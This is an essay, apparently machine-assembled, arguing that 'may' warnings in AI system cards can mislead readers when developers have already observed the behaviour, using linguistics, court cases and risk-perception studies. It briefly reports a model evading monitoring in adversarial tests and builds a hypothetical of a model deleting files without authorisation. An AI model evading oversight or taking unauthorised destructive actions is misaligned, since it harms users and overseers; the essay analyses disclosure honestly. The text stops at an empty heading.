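# Hedged Warnings in AI System Cards About Behavior Already Observed

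## System cards and the problem with "may"

A system card is a public document in which an AI developer describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it, what risks the tests revealed and what safeguards the developer added. Developers usually publish the card the day they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a description that would fit most system cards: "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" the model's safety risks before deployment.

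Besides results, system cards contain warnings, which often say that the model "may", "might", "could" or "can" do something harmful. This wording is reasonable when the developer does not know whether the model will do it. When the developer has already seen the model do it, the warning is still literally true, but it can lead readers to believe that the behavior has not been observed. US courts have spent years on a similar question about companies that described past events to investors as possible future ones.

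### From two pages to three hundred

The system card descends from the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper for a January 2019 conference, proposed that anyone who releases a trained machine-learning model should attach a record of one to two pages. The paper objected that people discovered a model's systematic errors only after it had gone into use. One of its examples was Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The record would list the model's intended uses, the data and metrics used to evaluate it, and its results for different groups of people, followed by ethical considerations and caveats. Its intended readers included engineers choosing between models, organizations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's outputs, who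 might use the card "to pursue remedies".

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that much of the model card consist of measurements, but they modeled the part on unsuitable uses on warning labels for food and toys. From the start, then, model cards have contained both warnings about what could go wrong with a kind of product and measurements of what did happen with a particular one. A developer who writes "may" about a behavior found in its own tests is wording a result as a warning when it belongs among the measurements.

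Early model cards fell well short of the proposal. According to the literature review in *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, Liang and colleagues analyzed a large number of cards in 2024 and found that developers often omitted the sections on evaluation and limitations or left them incomplete. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared published cards with AI ethics guidelines and found that developers wrote mostly about capabilities and reliability. It also observed that the people who consult model cards are often developers who want to build the model into their own products.

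*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with the step from "model" to "system". According to the paper, Meta argued that risk arises where data, model and product meet, so describing the model alone leaves too much out. Meta's own system cards, 22 by the paper's count, explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a long, more technical account of tests on a new model and its safeguards. Google prefers "model card", and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" with much the same function.

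The change is clearest in the cards' length. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, puts the assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 at six pages, and the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview at more than 200. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the length of the June 2026 card as 319 pages, and the reviewer admits to skipping parts of it. OpenAI has also increased the number of documents it publishes. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for image generators and a cybersecurity model, along with addenda for updates to existing models. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, is a small website with a page for each topic.

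Few people read a whole system card. Even Mowshowitz, one of the most regular outside reviewers, now concentrates on what is new in each one (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Most readers presumably see the summary and perhaps the section that concerns them, so the wording of the summary matters a good deal. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, objects that Anthropic's June card did report that the model had become worse on some safety tests, but quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

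Readers also have little to check the wording against. The developer writes the card about its own product, largely from its own tests. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators also tested various versions of the model. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card because these depended on internal testing frameworks, very large computing budgets or configurations that Anthropic does not offer to the public. Simula also found similar practices across the industry.

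Developers expect readers to pay attention to single words. Sixteen days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the summary's rating of alignment risk, roughly the risk of serious harm from the model's own misbehavior, from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. In the September card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic moved the rating back to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It is therefore hard to argue that the choice between "may" and "did" doesn't matter in a system card.

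### Runs, checkpoints and elicited behavior

Three terms from AI testing are needed to see what a developer knows when it writes a warning.

A run is one complete attempt by a model at a test task. Evaluators repeat the same task many times because a model given identical instructions can act differently each time. They then count how many of the total runs showed a particular behavior.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Anthropic calls these "snapshots" and states in the September card that its results come from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. Further training can remove a behavior or introduce one, so a developer that saw an early checkpoint delete files has learned less about the model it sells than about that checkpoint.

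Elicited behavior is behavior that appears in a test designed to bring it out. In one test in the GPT-5.6 card, evaluators give the model a task in which it could overwrite a user's changes and data, and measure whether it finishes without doing so. Other tests elicit behavior more forcefully. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), evaluators instructed the model to evade the systems that monitor it, and it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that this finding rests largely on such adversarial tests. They show that the model can evade monitoring when instructed to, but not that it would do so during an ordinary task.

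### Forty deletions in a thousand runs

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model as an office assistant on a realistic copy of a company's files. In each run, the model receives an ordinary request, such as organizing a project folder, that does not permit it to delete anything. In 40 of 1,000 runs on the final checkpoint, the version about to be released, the model deletes files anyway. The developer has the logs of all 40 runs, but the system card's only statement on the subject is that the model "may take actions the user did not authorize".

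The sentence is true, but a developer that had seen no deletions in 1,000 runs could have printed it too. If the runs are independent, zero deletions in 1,000 suggests, at 95% confidence, a true rate below about 0.3% under the test conditions. Forty deletions suggest a rate between about 3% and 5.4%. The same wording fits both results, even though the rates differ by roughly a factor of ten, and it would also fit 900 deletions. It also doesn't specify what the model did, since an unauthorized action could be sending an unrequested email or deleting an archive.

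Organizations that adopt AI systems use cards to make this kind of decision. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, regard known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful thing in a card, because an organization that knows about them can add guardrails or have a person check the output before anyone acts on it. They also want evaluation figures for estimating how likely a hazard is and how much damage it would do, but an organization could estimate neither from the invented warning.

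Suppose a hospital wants the model to organize scanned patient records. Its managers read the sentence in the card as the sort of caution that comes with all software, and they give the model the same access to the archive as a clerk. If they had known the count, they could have calculated that at 50 tasks a day, a 4% rate means two unauthorized deletions daily, perhaps including records a doctor will want that afternoon. The rate on the hospital's own files might be higher or lower than in the test, but managers who knew the figure would probably let the model read and sort the records but not delete them, or would wait for a better model.

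A software company might decide the other way. Its programmers keep their code in a system that stores every earlier version, so they can undo most deletions and lose only time. If restoring the files takes a quarter of an hour, 40 deletions take up ten hours for every 1,000 tasks, and the company may well find the model worth that. But it needs enough warning to prepare. At a 4% rate, the chance of getting through *n* tasks without a deletion is 0.96 to the power *n*, which drops below one half at the seventeenth task. A team of five who each hand the model four tasks a day would probably see a deletion on the first day, and would want copies of any files that the version system does not cover. They could also compare the 4% with the figure for a rival model, if the rival's developer had published one.

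The sentence as printed is nearly useless to a regulator. It applies to practically every model that can operate a computer, so it gives the regulator no reason to ask further questions about this one. With the count, a regulator could ask whether the deletions followed a pattern, what the developer changed between the test and the release, whether it ran the test again, and whether it told its customers. The regulator could also request the 40 logs and hold the next model to this one's figure.

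Most of these decisions depend on the number, so part of the warning's fault is that it gives none. But "may" also leaves readers unaware that the behavior has already been observed. If the developer had written that the model sometimes deleted files without permission during testing, the hospital would still have had no figure to multiply, though it would have known there was one to ask for.

A warning can end up worded this way for innocent reasons. The person drafting the summary might be thinking of future customers, for whom "may" is accurate. Or a lawyer might have carried the sentence over from the previous card, written before anyone had run the test. Either way, the hospital doesn't learn from the warning that the behavior has already been observed.

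### The argument in numbered premises

The case against the warning has the following form.

1. Readers take the conditional warning to suggest that the developer has not observed the behavior.
2. The developer has observed the behavior, and knows that it has.
3. The difference is material to readers: a reasonable reader would see it as significantly changing the information available.

Therefore the warning misleads, even if every word of it is true.

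The argument depends on all three premises, which need different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 is a claim about how people understand English, which experiments can test. Premise 2 requires checking the developer's records and, harder, deciding how closely a behavior in a test must resemble the one in the warning to count as the same. Premise 3 depends on what readers would do with the information, which may differ between a hospital and a software company. The argument does not depend on what the developer intended, although intent may matter a great deal to a court.

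Each premise can be disputed. Companies that investors have sued over similar warnings dispute premise 1, arguing that a risk warning concerns the future and implies nothing about the past. "May" can also describe what happens now and then, as in "the drug may cause drowsiness". A developer can dispute premise 2 by arguing that the behavior evaluators provoked is not the behavior the warning is about. It could cite a caution that OpenAI attaches to some of its deliberately difficult tests, that their error rates do not represent average traffic. A developer can dispute premise 3 if it considers the rate too low to matter. OpenAI made a similar judgment about GPT-5.6 Sol when it said that a forecast rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% did not "materially change" the model's overall risk profile, though it printed both figures so readers could disagree.

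## What "may" says and what it suggests

Premise 1 is that readers take a conditional warning (a statement that something "may" or "could" happen) to suggest that the developer has not observed it. The dictionary meaning of "may" does not include "not observed so far", so readers who conclude this have inferred it. How good the inference is depends on which sense of "may" they have in mind and what they assume about the writer.

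### The uncertainty reading and the sometimes reading

"May" can mean that something is or will be true for all the speaker knows. Someone who says that a parcel may be at the neighbor's house, for example, does not know where it is. Linguists call this uncertainty reading epistemic. "May" can also mean that something happens on some occasions. A drug company that prints "may cause drowsiness" on a box knows that some patients get drowsy. Linguists have several names for this sometimes reading, including "existential" and "sporadic".

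On the standard account, which Kaufmann (2026) calls the compatibility semantics, a verb like "may" means that something is compatible with a body of information or rules. When "may" expresses uncertainty, that body is what the speaker knows, so "The model may delete files" is true as long as nothing the developer knows rules deletion out. For uses that don't concern knowledge, such as ability and permission, Kaufmann proposes treating the verbs instead as existential quantifiers, a class that includes "some" and "sometimes". A claim that something sometimes happens is true only if it happens on at least one real occasion.

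The simplest way to tell the readings apart is to paraphrase. A sentence has the uncertainty reading if "perhaps" or "for all we know" can replace "may" without changing the message, and the sometimes reading if "sometimes" can. "The parcel may be at the neighbor's" has the uncertainty reading, because "perhaps the parcel is at the neighbor's" keeps the message and "the parcel is sometimes at the neighbor's" doesn't. "This drug may cause drowsiness" has the sometimes reading, because "perhaps this drug causes drowsiness" would suggest that trials hadn't settled the question. But the invented warning from the file-deletion case, that a model "may take actions the user did not authorize", fits both readings, since a developer could sensibly write either "perhaps it takes such actions" or "it sometimes takes such actions".

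*Sporadic aspect as a pragmatic enrichment of dynamic root modality* (Barbet and de Saussure, 2012) collects further tests. One compares the negative that each reading conveys. "Perhaps the model deletes files" ordinarily conveys that perhaps it doesn't, while "The model sometimes deletes files" conveys only that on other occasions it doesn't. A developer with forty logs of deletions knows that the model deletes files, but a reader who takes "may" to express uncertainty will think it possible that the model never does.

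Another test uses the word "every", though warnings in system cards rarely contain it. Arregui (2021), in *Anyone might but everyone won't*, discusses an example by Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou. Observers outside a student residence see some windows lit and some dark, and they know that the students always turn off their lights when they go out. They don't know who lives where, so any student they name may have left. Even so, speakers judge "every student may have left" to be false, because they hear it as "perhaps all the students have left", which the lit windows rule out. Suppose a developer repeats ten tasks a hundred times each and finds a few deletions in every one. "Every task may end in a deletion" is false if it means that perhaps they all do, every time, and true if it means that each of them sometimes does.

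The test most relevant to system cards, which Barbet and de Saussure take from the linguist Robin Lakoff, compares "may" with "can". If Jean has never been odious, "Jean can be odious" is false, but "Jean may be odious" can still be true. Barbet and de Saussure conclude that a speaker who uses "can" explicitly communicates the sometimes reading, whereas with "may" the listener only infers it. Their example for "may" is a line from a biology text stating that lamellae, thin layers in a cell, "may arise de novo". Biologists will assume that this does happen, but the statement could still be true if it never does. The evidence is linguists' judgments about example sentences, and not all linguists agree. A reviewer of the paper doubted the judgment about "can", and Frank Palmer, who wrote much of the early work on English modal verbs, thought the uncertainty reading could account for both.

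### Hedges on content and hedges on commitment

In 1973 the linguist George Lakoff gave "hedge" its technical sense, using it for expressions that make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. He was interested in categories. Calling a robin "sort of a bird" is wrong, but the phrase suits a penguin. Hedges like this change what the speaker is claiming. Linguists later extended the term to expressions such as "I think" and "probably", which change how committed the speaker is to the claim, but not the claim itself.

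After studying how doctors in a large pediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) distinguished hedges on content, which they called approximators, from hedges on commitment, which they called shields (*On hedging in physician-physician discourse*). *Hedging in different types of discourse*, by Gribanova and Gaidukova, applies this scheme to interviews and political speeches, using two subtypes of each kind of hedge. A developer describing the file deletions could use any of the four. The approximators are rounders, as in "about 4% of runs", and adaptors, as in "the model more or less ignored its instructions". The shields are plausibility shields, as in "we believe the model deleted the files", and attribution shields, as in "according to an outside tester, the model deleted the files".

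"May" can express uncertainty or mean "sometimes". When it expresses uncertainty, it is a shield, a hedge in the usual sense, because it weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. When it means "sometimes", it works more like an approximator, because the speaker fully commits to the more modest claim that the thing happens now and then.

Shields are useful in a hospital. A doctor who tells a colleague at noon that a child may have a blood infection is conveying how much anyone knows. Suppose the laboratory confirms the infection at three. At four the doctor, who has read the result, says the same thing to the doctor taking over. The sentence is still true, but the second doctor will assume the result isn't back yet and may wait for it before choosing a drug.

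### How readers get from "may" to "not observed"

The second doctor has drawn an implicature, which is what a listener reasonably infers from an utterance beyond its literal meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term. In *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The last remark literally means only that the friend has not been to prison, but the listener will wonder whether he might steal.

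Grice explained such inferences by assuming that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and he listed maxims that cooperative speakers follow. The maxim of quantity is to be as informative as the exchange requires. Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car, where the helper should hand over four screws, not two, if the job needs four. The maxim of quality is not to say what one believes is false or lacks adequate evidence for, and the maxim of relation is to be relevant. According to the course handout *Grice's System*, a listener works out an implicature by asking what the speaker must think if he is still observing the maxims.

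For the warning about unauthorized actions, the reasoning has six steps.

1. The developer wrote that the model "may" take such actions.
2. It could have written that the model did take them in testing. That statement is stronger and hardly longer, and it is relevant to anyone deciding whether to use the model.
3. A cooperative developer would have made the stronger statement if it had the evidence.
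4. So the developer does not know that the model took such actions in testing.
5. But the developer ran the tests and has the results, so it knows whether the model did.
6. So the model did not.

Quantity alone gets the reader only to step 4. *Explaining quantity implicatures* gives the example of a speaker who says that John has two children. Strictly, the listener can conclude only that the speaker doesn't know of any more. To conclude that there are no more, the listener has to assume that the speaker is an expert on John's family. *Approaches to scalar inferences* (2025), a survey of the theories, calls this the competence assumption. It often fails in ordinary talk because people discuss many things they know little about, but it is about as safe as it can be when a developer describes its own tests. If a reader doubts that the developer tested for the behavior, the reasoning stops at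 step 4, and the reader concludes that nobody knows. In the deletion case, both this conclusion and the stronger one are false.

Grice also described the clash between quantity and quality that makes an honest "may" necessary. A speaker sometimes cannot be as informative as the listener would like without saying something they lack evidence for. Readers who see "may" suppose that the developer was in this position, but a developer with forty logs had the evidence to say more. It gave less information than the maxim of quantity requires and didn't signal this. Grice wrote that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim will in some cases be "liable to mislead". He contrasted this with opting out, where the speaker openly declines to say more. A developer that wrote "we are withholding our test results on this point for security reasons" would be opting out, and its readers would have no grounds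 for step 4.

Grice's maxim is about information and doesn't mention scales, so step 2 can apply to "may" and "did" even though they don't form one. A linguist could object that textbook implicatures of this kind rest on a scale of words, such as "some" and "all", which are supposed to be equally complex and of the same part of speech. The usual partner of "may" is a word for certainty. *The Acquisition of Epistemic Modality* (Ozturk and Papafragou, 2015) gives the example that "the toy may be under the sofa" implies that it is not certain to be there. But Geurts, in *Quantity Implicatures*, complains that the literature's heavy focus on scalar implicatures has distorted its view of quantity implicatures as a whole. A better reason for caution is that "did" has to be stronger than "may". It is stronger if the model that deleted the files is the one on sale, since that model may do again what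 it did last month. If only an early checkpoint deleted files, a reader has less reason to expect the developer to mention it.

Step 3 has a weakness too, because the developer has something to sell. *Approaches to scalar inferences* points out that different exchanges have different rules. For example, nobody expects a job applicant to talk at length about his faults. A reader who thinks of a system card as a job interview will infer little from a missing "did". But developers present their cards as reports of what they found, which invites readers to expect findings. And people still draw inferences when interests conflict. The same paper describes a game show in which five of a hundred boxes contain a million dollars. If the host announces that there is a prize in box 20 or 25, contestants will conclude that only one of the two has a prize, although the host has no duty to help them.

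A rival theory is that these inferences come from a silent "only" in the grammar of the sentence, so that "likely" means "only likely". Its supporters still rely on Grice to explain how listeners infer that a speaker doesn't know something, so step 4 holds under either theory. Experiments are needed to find out how many readers go through such steps.

### "May, and in testing did"

Grice's followers have a standard test for whether something is an implicature or part of the literal meaning, which is to deny it and see whether the result is a contradiction. *Approaches to scalar inferences* applies this test to "likely". Someone can say "It is likely to rain; in fact, it is certain" without contradiction, so "not certain" is only an implicature of "likely". But "It is likely to rain; in fact, it is impossible" is a contradiction, so "possible" is part of the word's literal meaning.

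"The model may delete files without permission, and in testing it did" is also acceptable. The reader reached step 4 because the stronger statement was missing. The second half supplies that statement, so the reader no longer has a reason to think the developer lacked evidence for it. The first half still literally means that deletion is possible. If "may" is read as "sometimes", there is nothing to cancel, because the second half gives an instance of what the first half claims.

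The test shows that a company defending its "may" is right that the word is compatible with any number of past events. It also shows that the writer could have prevented the inference, in this case by adding five words.

Cancellation doesn't always sound natural, as an example in the survey shows. A parent asked whether they qualify for a state benefit that requires at least two children can say "I have two children; in fact, I have four", because the first part answers the question. The same reply is bizarre if the question was how many children the parent has. By analogy, "may" followed by "did" reads naturally in a list of precautions, which is mainly meant to make users careful. Under a heading such as "What we found in testing", it would seem to answer a different question, and a reader would wonder why the writer hadn't begun with the forty deletions. Writers have fewer innocent reasons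 to use "may" as a passage comes closer to reporting results.

### Four harder cases

A group of institutional investors illustrated the problem in a brief filed in a lawsuit over Facebook's warnings about data misuse. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow (2024) reproduces the example in *Facebook Seeks Supreme Court Review of Item 105 Risk Factor Disclosures*. A customer renting a car asks the rental agent what might go wrong on the trip. The agent answers that if a tire gets punctured, the customer could be stranded for a few days. He doesn't mention that this car already has a puncture, which the company has failed to patch properly.

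The customer thinks that two uncertain things have to happen, first a puncture and then a breakdown far from help. Suppose the chance of a puncture is 2%, and the chance that a puncture leaves the driver stranded is 25%. The customer then estimates the risk at 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5%. But the tire is already punctured, so the risk is 25%, fifty times as high. Only the "if" in the warning is wrong, since the car might still make it and "could be stranded" is therefore accurate.

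Grice's steps fit the case well because the customer asked a direct question and the agent is the expert on the car. But the investors' example is more extreme than most system cards. A hole in a tire lasts the whole trip, whereas a model that deleted files in 40 of 1,000 runs did not delete any in the other 960. A closer parallel would be an agent who knows that 40 of the last 1,000 trips in this type of car ended with a flat tire. He would also mislead the customer if he said only that a flat could happen, but the customer might reasonably take the car anyway.

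In Amalgamated Bank's *Brief for Respondents*, from the same lawsuit, the shareholders suing Facebook add the example of a teenager who tells his parents that he may fail one of his final exams when he has already failed one. They explain, much as Grice would have, that listeners expect a speaker not to talk hypothetically about something that has already happened. According to the shareholders, Facebook replied that nobody who reads such a warning would feel misled to learn that such an event had happened before.

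A warning that a particular dog "may" bite suggests that it hasn't bitten anyone, but a warning about dogs in general doesn't suggest that no dog ever has. A visitor who reads "this dog may bite" on a gate would be surprised to learn that the dog had bitten three people that month. "Dogs may bite" appears to support Facebook because it misleads nobody, but that is only because everybody already knows that dogs have bitten people, so the listener has no reason to wonder why the speaker didn't say so. The shareholders concede a similar case. Costco has hundreds of warehouses, and a general warning from the company about fires might not mislead anyone even if one of them had recently burned. "AI models may make mistakes" is a general warning of this kind. "This model may delete your files" is about a particular model, so it suggests, like the sign on the gate, that the model hasn't done so.

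If the developer never tested whether the model deletes files, "may" is the right word, and premise 2 of the argument fails because there is no observation to conceal. But this honest "may" can leave as false an impression as an evasive one. Readers might assume that the developer tested for something so important, and then infer, by steps 5 and 6, that the tests found nothing. The developer can prevent this only by adding that it did not test for the behavior.

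A developer might write, "The model may delete files without permission. It did so in 40 of 1,000 test runs." This wouldn't mislead readers, because the figures immediately cancel the implicature. It is much less clear whether the warning misleads if the figures come 200 pages later. A determined reader can connect the two passages, but anyone who reads only the summary gets the implicature without the correction. Putting the figures first works better still. If the developer then adds that the model may also delete customers' files, "may" expresses real uncertainty about whether customers will see what the testers saw.

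### Lying and misleading

A developer that writes that its model "may" do something, when it has forty logs of the model doing it, has not lied, if lying means stating what one believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among the purposes that implicature serves. Many people feel that misleading is less bad than lying. The traditional reason is that the listener draws the false conclusion himself and so shares the blame for it.

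The philosopher Jennifer Saul rejected this in her 2012 book *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said*. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he has put any peanuts in the food, he truthfully says no. It is hard to believe he would have behaved any worse by lying. Saul thought that preferring to mislead rather than lie might reveal something about a person's character, but that it doesn't generally make the act better. She allowed for exceptions such as testimony in court, where the questioning lawyer is supposed to notice an evasive answer and press for a full one.

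Her critics disagree with her in opposite directions. Felix Timmermann and Emanuel Viebahn argued in 2021 that liars commit themselves to something false while misleaders avoid doing so, and that this can make a lie worse, though in some cases it makes the lie better. Clea Rees argued in 2014 that misleading is generally worse because it exploits greater trust. The victim of a lie only has to believe what the liar states, while someone who is misled has also cooperated with the speaker by working out what he meant.

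How much blame a system card's reader shares for a false belief depends largely on whether she is more like the lawyer, who can press for a fuller answer, or the dinner guest. A regulator with the power to demand the logs is like the lawyer. A hospital manager who has only the card can't press anyone, so the argument that she shares the blame is weak. The dispute is about deliberate misleading, so it doesn't cover a warning that someone copied from last year's card without thinking.

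### The best defense of "may"

A developer's best defense is that it used "may" to mean "sometimes". The model deleted files in forty runs out of a thousand, which is "on some occasions", so on that reading the warning is accurate and anyone who infers that the model never deleted files has misunderstood it. This use of "may" appears on medicine labels and is common in technical writing. Barbet and de Saussure report that Palmer considered it typical of scientific language, and a system card is a technical document.

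The defense can draw on another of their observations. Saying that Jean can be odious would be pointless if it meant only that he is capable of it, as everyone is. Listeners therefore assume that he has been odious, perhaps more often than most people. A reader could likewise reason that a developer wouldn't warn of deleted files unless it had seen some. This is a serious objection to premise 1, since equally sensible assumptions about the speaker lead to the opposite conclusion. It is strongest when a card contains only a few specific warnings, because any one item in a list of everything that could conceivably go wrong suggests very little.

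The defense is weakened by the wording of the warning, which allows both readings and leaves readers to choose based on what they already know. In Barbet and de Saussure's example, people who hear in French that lions *peuvent* ("can" or "may") be dangerous understand that some lions are, or that lions sometimes are, because they know about lions. If the sentence is about ligers, the offspring of a lion and a tigress, most people fall back on the uncertainty reading because they know nothing about the animal. Readers of English "may" should be even more inclined toward uncertainty, if Barbet and de Saussure are right that the "sometimes" reading of "may" is itself only an implicature. Almost everyone except the developer is similarly unfamiliar with a newly released model. Patients can guess that the side effects on a drug label turned up in trials, but most readers of a system card have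 no such knowledge, and the card may well use the same "may" for dangers that nobody has yet seen.

Replacing "may" with "can" would partly fix the ambiguity. "Can" more readily suggests that the behavior sometimes happens, but "the model can delete files" could also describe a feature. A developer could avoid this by writing "the model sometimes deletes files".

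## How readers interpret hedged warnings in experiments

According to Premise 1, people who read that a model "may" delete files will tend to believe that the developer has not seen it do so. No experiment appears to have tested this on readers of system cards. Psychologists and linguists have run many experiments on similar wording, mostly in warnings about drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and some results seem to contradict the premise. In experiments on drug leaflets, for example, vague words make people overestimate the danger.

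A warning can independently affect a reader's beliefs about how likely the harm is, whether it has already happened, and how sure the writer is. In the file-deletion case, where the model deleted files in 40 of 1,000 runs, a deletion is fairly unlikely on any one task, but deletions have happened and the developer is sure of it. When a forecast gives a 90% chance of snow, snow is very likely but hasn't fallen yet. A warning can therefore raise a reader's estimate of the likelihood and still leave her thinking that nothing has happened. Premise 1 is about whether the harm has happened, but most of the experiments measured how likely people thought the harm was.

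### From "may" to "not certain"

The closest evidence comes from experiments on 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words, published by Bob van Tiel and colleagues in 2016. Participants read a remark such as "She is intelligent" and said whether they would conclude that the speaker thought she was not brilliant. Their answers differed between word pairs, although earlier research had concentrated on "some" and "all" and assumed that other pairs worked the same way. Linglib's *Scalar Diversity*, an online record of the data, lists how often participants drew this kind of conclusion, from 4% for "content" and "happy" to 100% for "cheap" and "free".

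The pair "may" and "will" ranked near the top. In the first experiment, 87% of participants concluded from "may" that the speaker would not have said "will". In a second experiment, which used more informative sentences, 89% did. For "possible" and "certain", the figures were 92% and 93%.

The samples were small, with 25 people in the first experiment and 29 in the second. The task also prompts the inference, because the question mentions the stronger word. Fewer participants draw the inference in another common task, where they judge whether the weaker statement is true of a situation that the stronger one also fits. Geurts averaged ten experiments of that type and got 57% for "some", compared with 96% in van Tiel's first experiment.

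The inference that participants accepted is also weaker than premise 1. Someone who hears "it may rain" and concludes that the speaker wouldn't say "it will rain" might think only that the speaker isn't certain. This corresponds to step 4 of the reasoning based on Grice, that the developer doesn't know of any deletions. The experiments didn't test whether people go on to step 6, that there were no deletions.

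Van Tiel and colleagues didn't test "did" either, though there is some reason to expect a high rate for it. On average, people inferred that the stronger word didn't apply about 62% of the time when it was the endpoint of its scale, as "free" is for "cheap", and about 25% of the time when it wasn't. "Did" looks like an endpoint, since nothing is more certain to happen than what has already happened. But the six properties of word pairs that the researchers measured explained only 22% of the variation in people's answers, so this is a weak basis for predicting the rate for a new pair.

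### "May cause cancer" and "causes cancer"

Rohde, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk*, analyzed an experiment that compared health messages with and without "may". The participants were 799 US adults from an online panel. About half read a message without "may", such as "Drinking alcohol causes cancer", and the rest read the same message with "may". Participants rated on five-point scales how certain and strong the link was, based on the message, and how likely it was that alcohol causes cancer.

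Readers of the flat message rated the link about 0.43 points more certain and 0.24 points more likely. The differences would probably have been larger if the flat message had not irritated people. Its readers agreed more with statements such as "This message annoys me", and irritated readers believed the message less. Rohde and colleagues estimate that irritation reduced the effect on certainty by 0.11 points and the effect on likelihood by 0.13. These estimates are less reliable than the overall differences because the researchers could randomly assign the wording but not the irritation. Setting irritation aside, the flat wording raised certainty by 0.80 points among lighter drinkers but only 0.31 among heavy drinkers. A company that already relies on a model might resist an unhedged report about it in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

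The experiment's main weakness as evidence about system cards is that it tested a warning about alcohol. "Alcohol may cause cancer" is a general warning, like "dogs may bite", and many people already have views about alcohol. The researchers also had no reason to ask participants whether drinking had already given anyone cancer. The results show that "may" makes a writer seem less sure and a harm seem less likely, which is consistent with premise 1 but does not establish it.

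*Causal Language in Health Warning Labels and US Adults' Perception* (Hall, Grummon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 1,360 US adults compared four versions of a warning about cigarettes, sugary drinks or alcohol, worded with "causes", "contributes to", "can contribute to" or "may contribute to". About three quarters of participants chose "causes" as the most discouraging. But they saw all four versions together, so they could notice that "may contribute to" was the weakest, whereas someone reading a real warning sees only one version.

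"May" doesn't always weaken a warning. Katz, Byrne and colleagues (2019) tested cigarette labels written in the present tense or with "may", "can" or "will" on 317 low-income adult smokers and 321 middle-school students. Among the adults, the present tense produced stronger beliefs about the health risks only in men. Among the students, "may" worked better than the present tense. A result from one group of readers may therefore not hold for another, and nobody has run such a test on the people who choose AI models for hospitals.

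### Hedges that readers take as tact

A reader can also take a hedge as a polite way of giving bad news. Someone who says "you might be misinformed" often has no doubt about it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), studied how this reading affects estimates of risk. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same news about deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and said whether he had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to be tactful.

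Participants chose the probability that best matched a doctor's hedged warning, averaging 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness, the worse condition. Only 17.4% thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia, but 60% thought so about deafness. Participants who took the hedge as tact put the chance of deafness at 74%, compared with 55% for those who took it as doubt. Among the 295 people who took it as doubt both times, the gap between the insomnia and deafness estimates nearly disappeared.

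This is a problem for premise 1. A suspicious reader of a system card could read "may" as the developer's way of softening bad news about its own product, and conclude that the model does delete files. According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, several earlier experiments found that when listeners thought a speaker was protecting someone's dignity, they assumed the real probability was higher than the stated one.

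The doctor is a poor match for an AI developer, however, because he hedges to spare the patient's feelings, whereas a developer would hedge to protect itself. His news was also about the patient's future, so the experiment did not test how readers interpret hedges about something that has already happened, and it tested only one word. Still, it suggests that "may" misleads trusting readers more than suspicious ones, and that the effect of suspicion might grow with the severity of the harm.

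### What readers expect from "can"

Karl Halvor Teigen and his colleagues study which outcome a word like "possible" brings to mind, rather than how probable it sounds. *Verbal Probabilities*, by Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková, used the example of laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People used "certain" for durations near the bottom of the range and "possible" for those at or near the top, which few batteries reach. "Can" has a similar effect. According to *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013), predictions of what can happen are extreme, but people believe them to be probable.

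Suppose that 39 of the 40 deletions in the office-assistant test removed a single temporary file and one removed a whole archive. The developer could truthfully write that the model "can delete entire archives". Readers would probably picture an archive disappearing and overestimate how often that happens. They would be frightened by something that occurred once in 1,000 runs and would not learn of the other 39 deletions.

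In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen report five experiments in which participants estimated how many users would experience the effects of cosmetics, drugs and other products. Participants judged that side effects described with "can" were more frequent than the intended benefits. This gives some support to a developer's claim that readers understand such warnings to mean "sometimes". But the participants had to give a frequency, which encouraged them to think of the side effects as real events, and the verb was "can", not "may".

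### Words and numbers on drug leaflets

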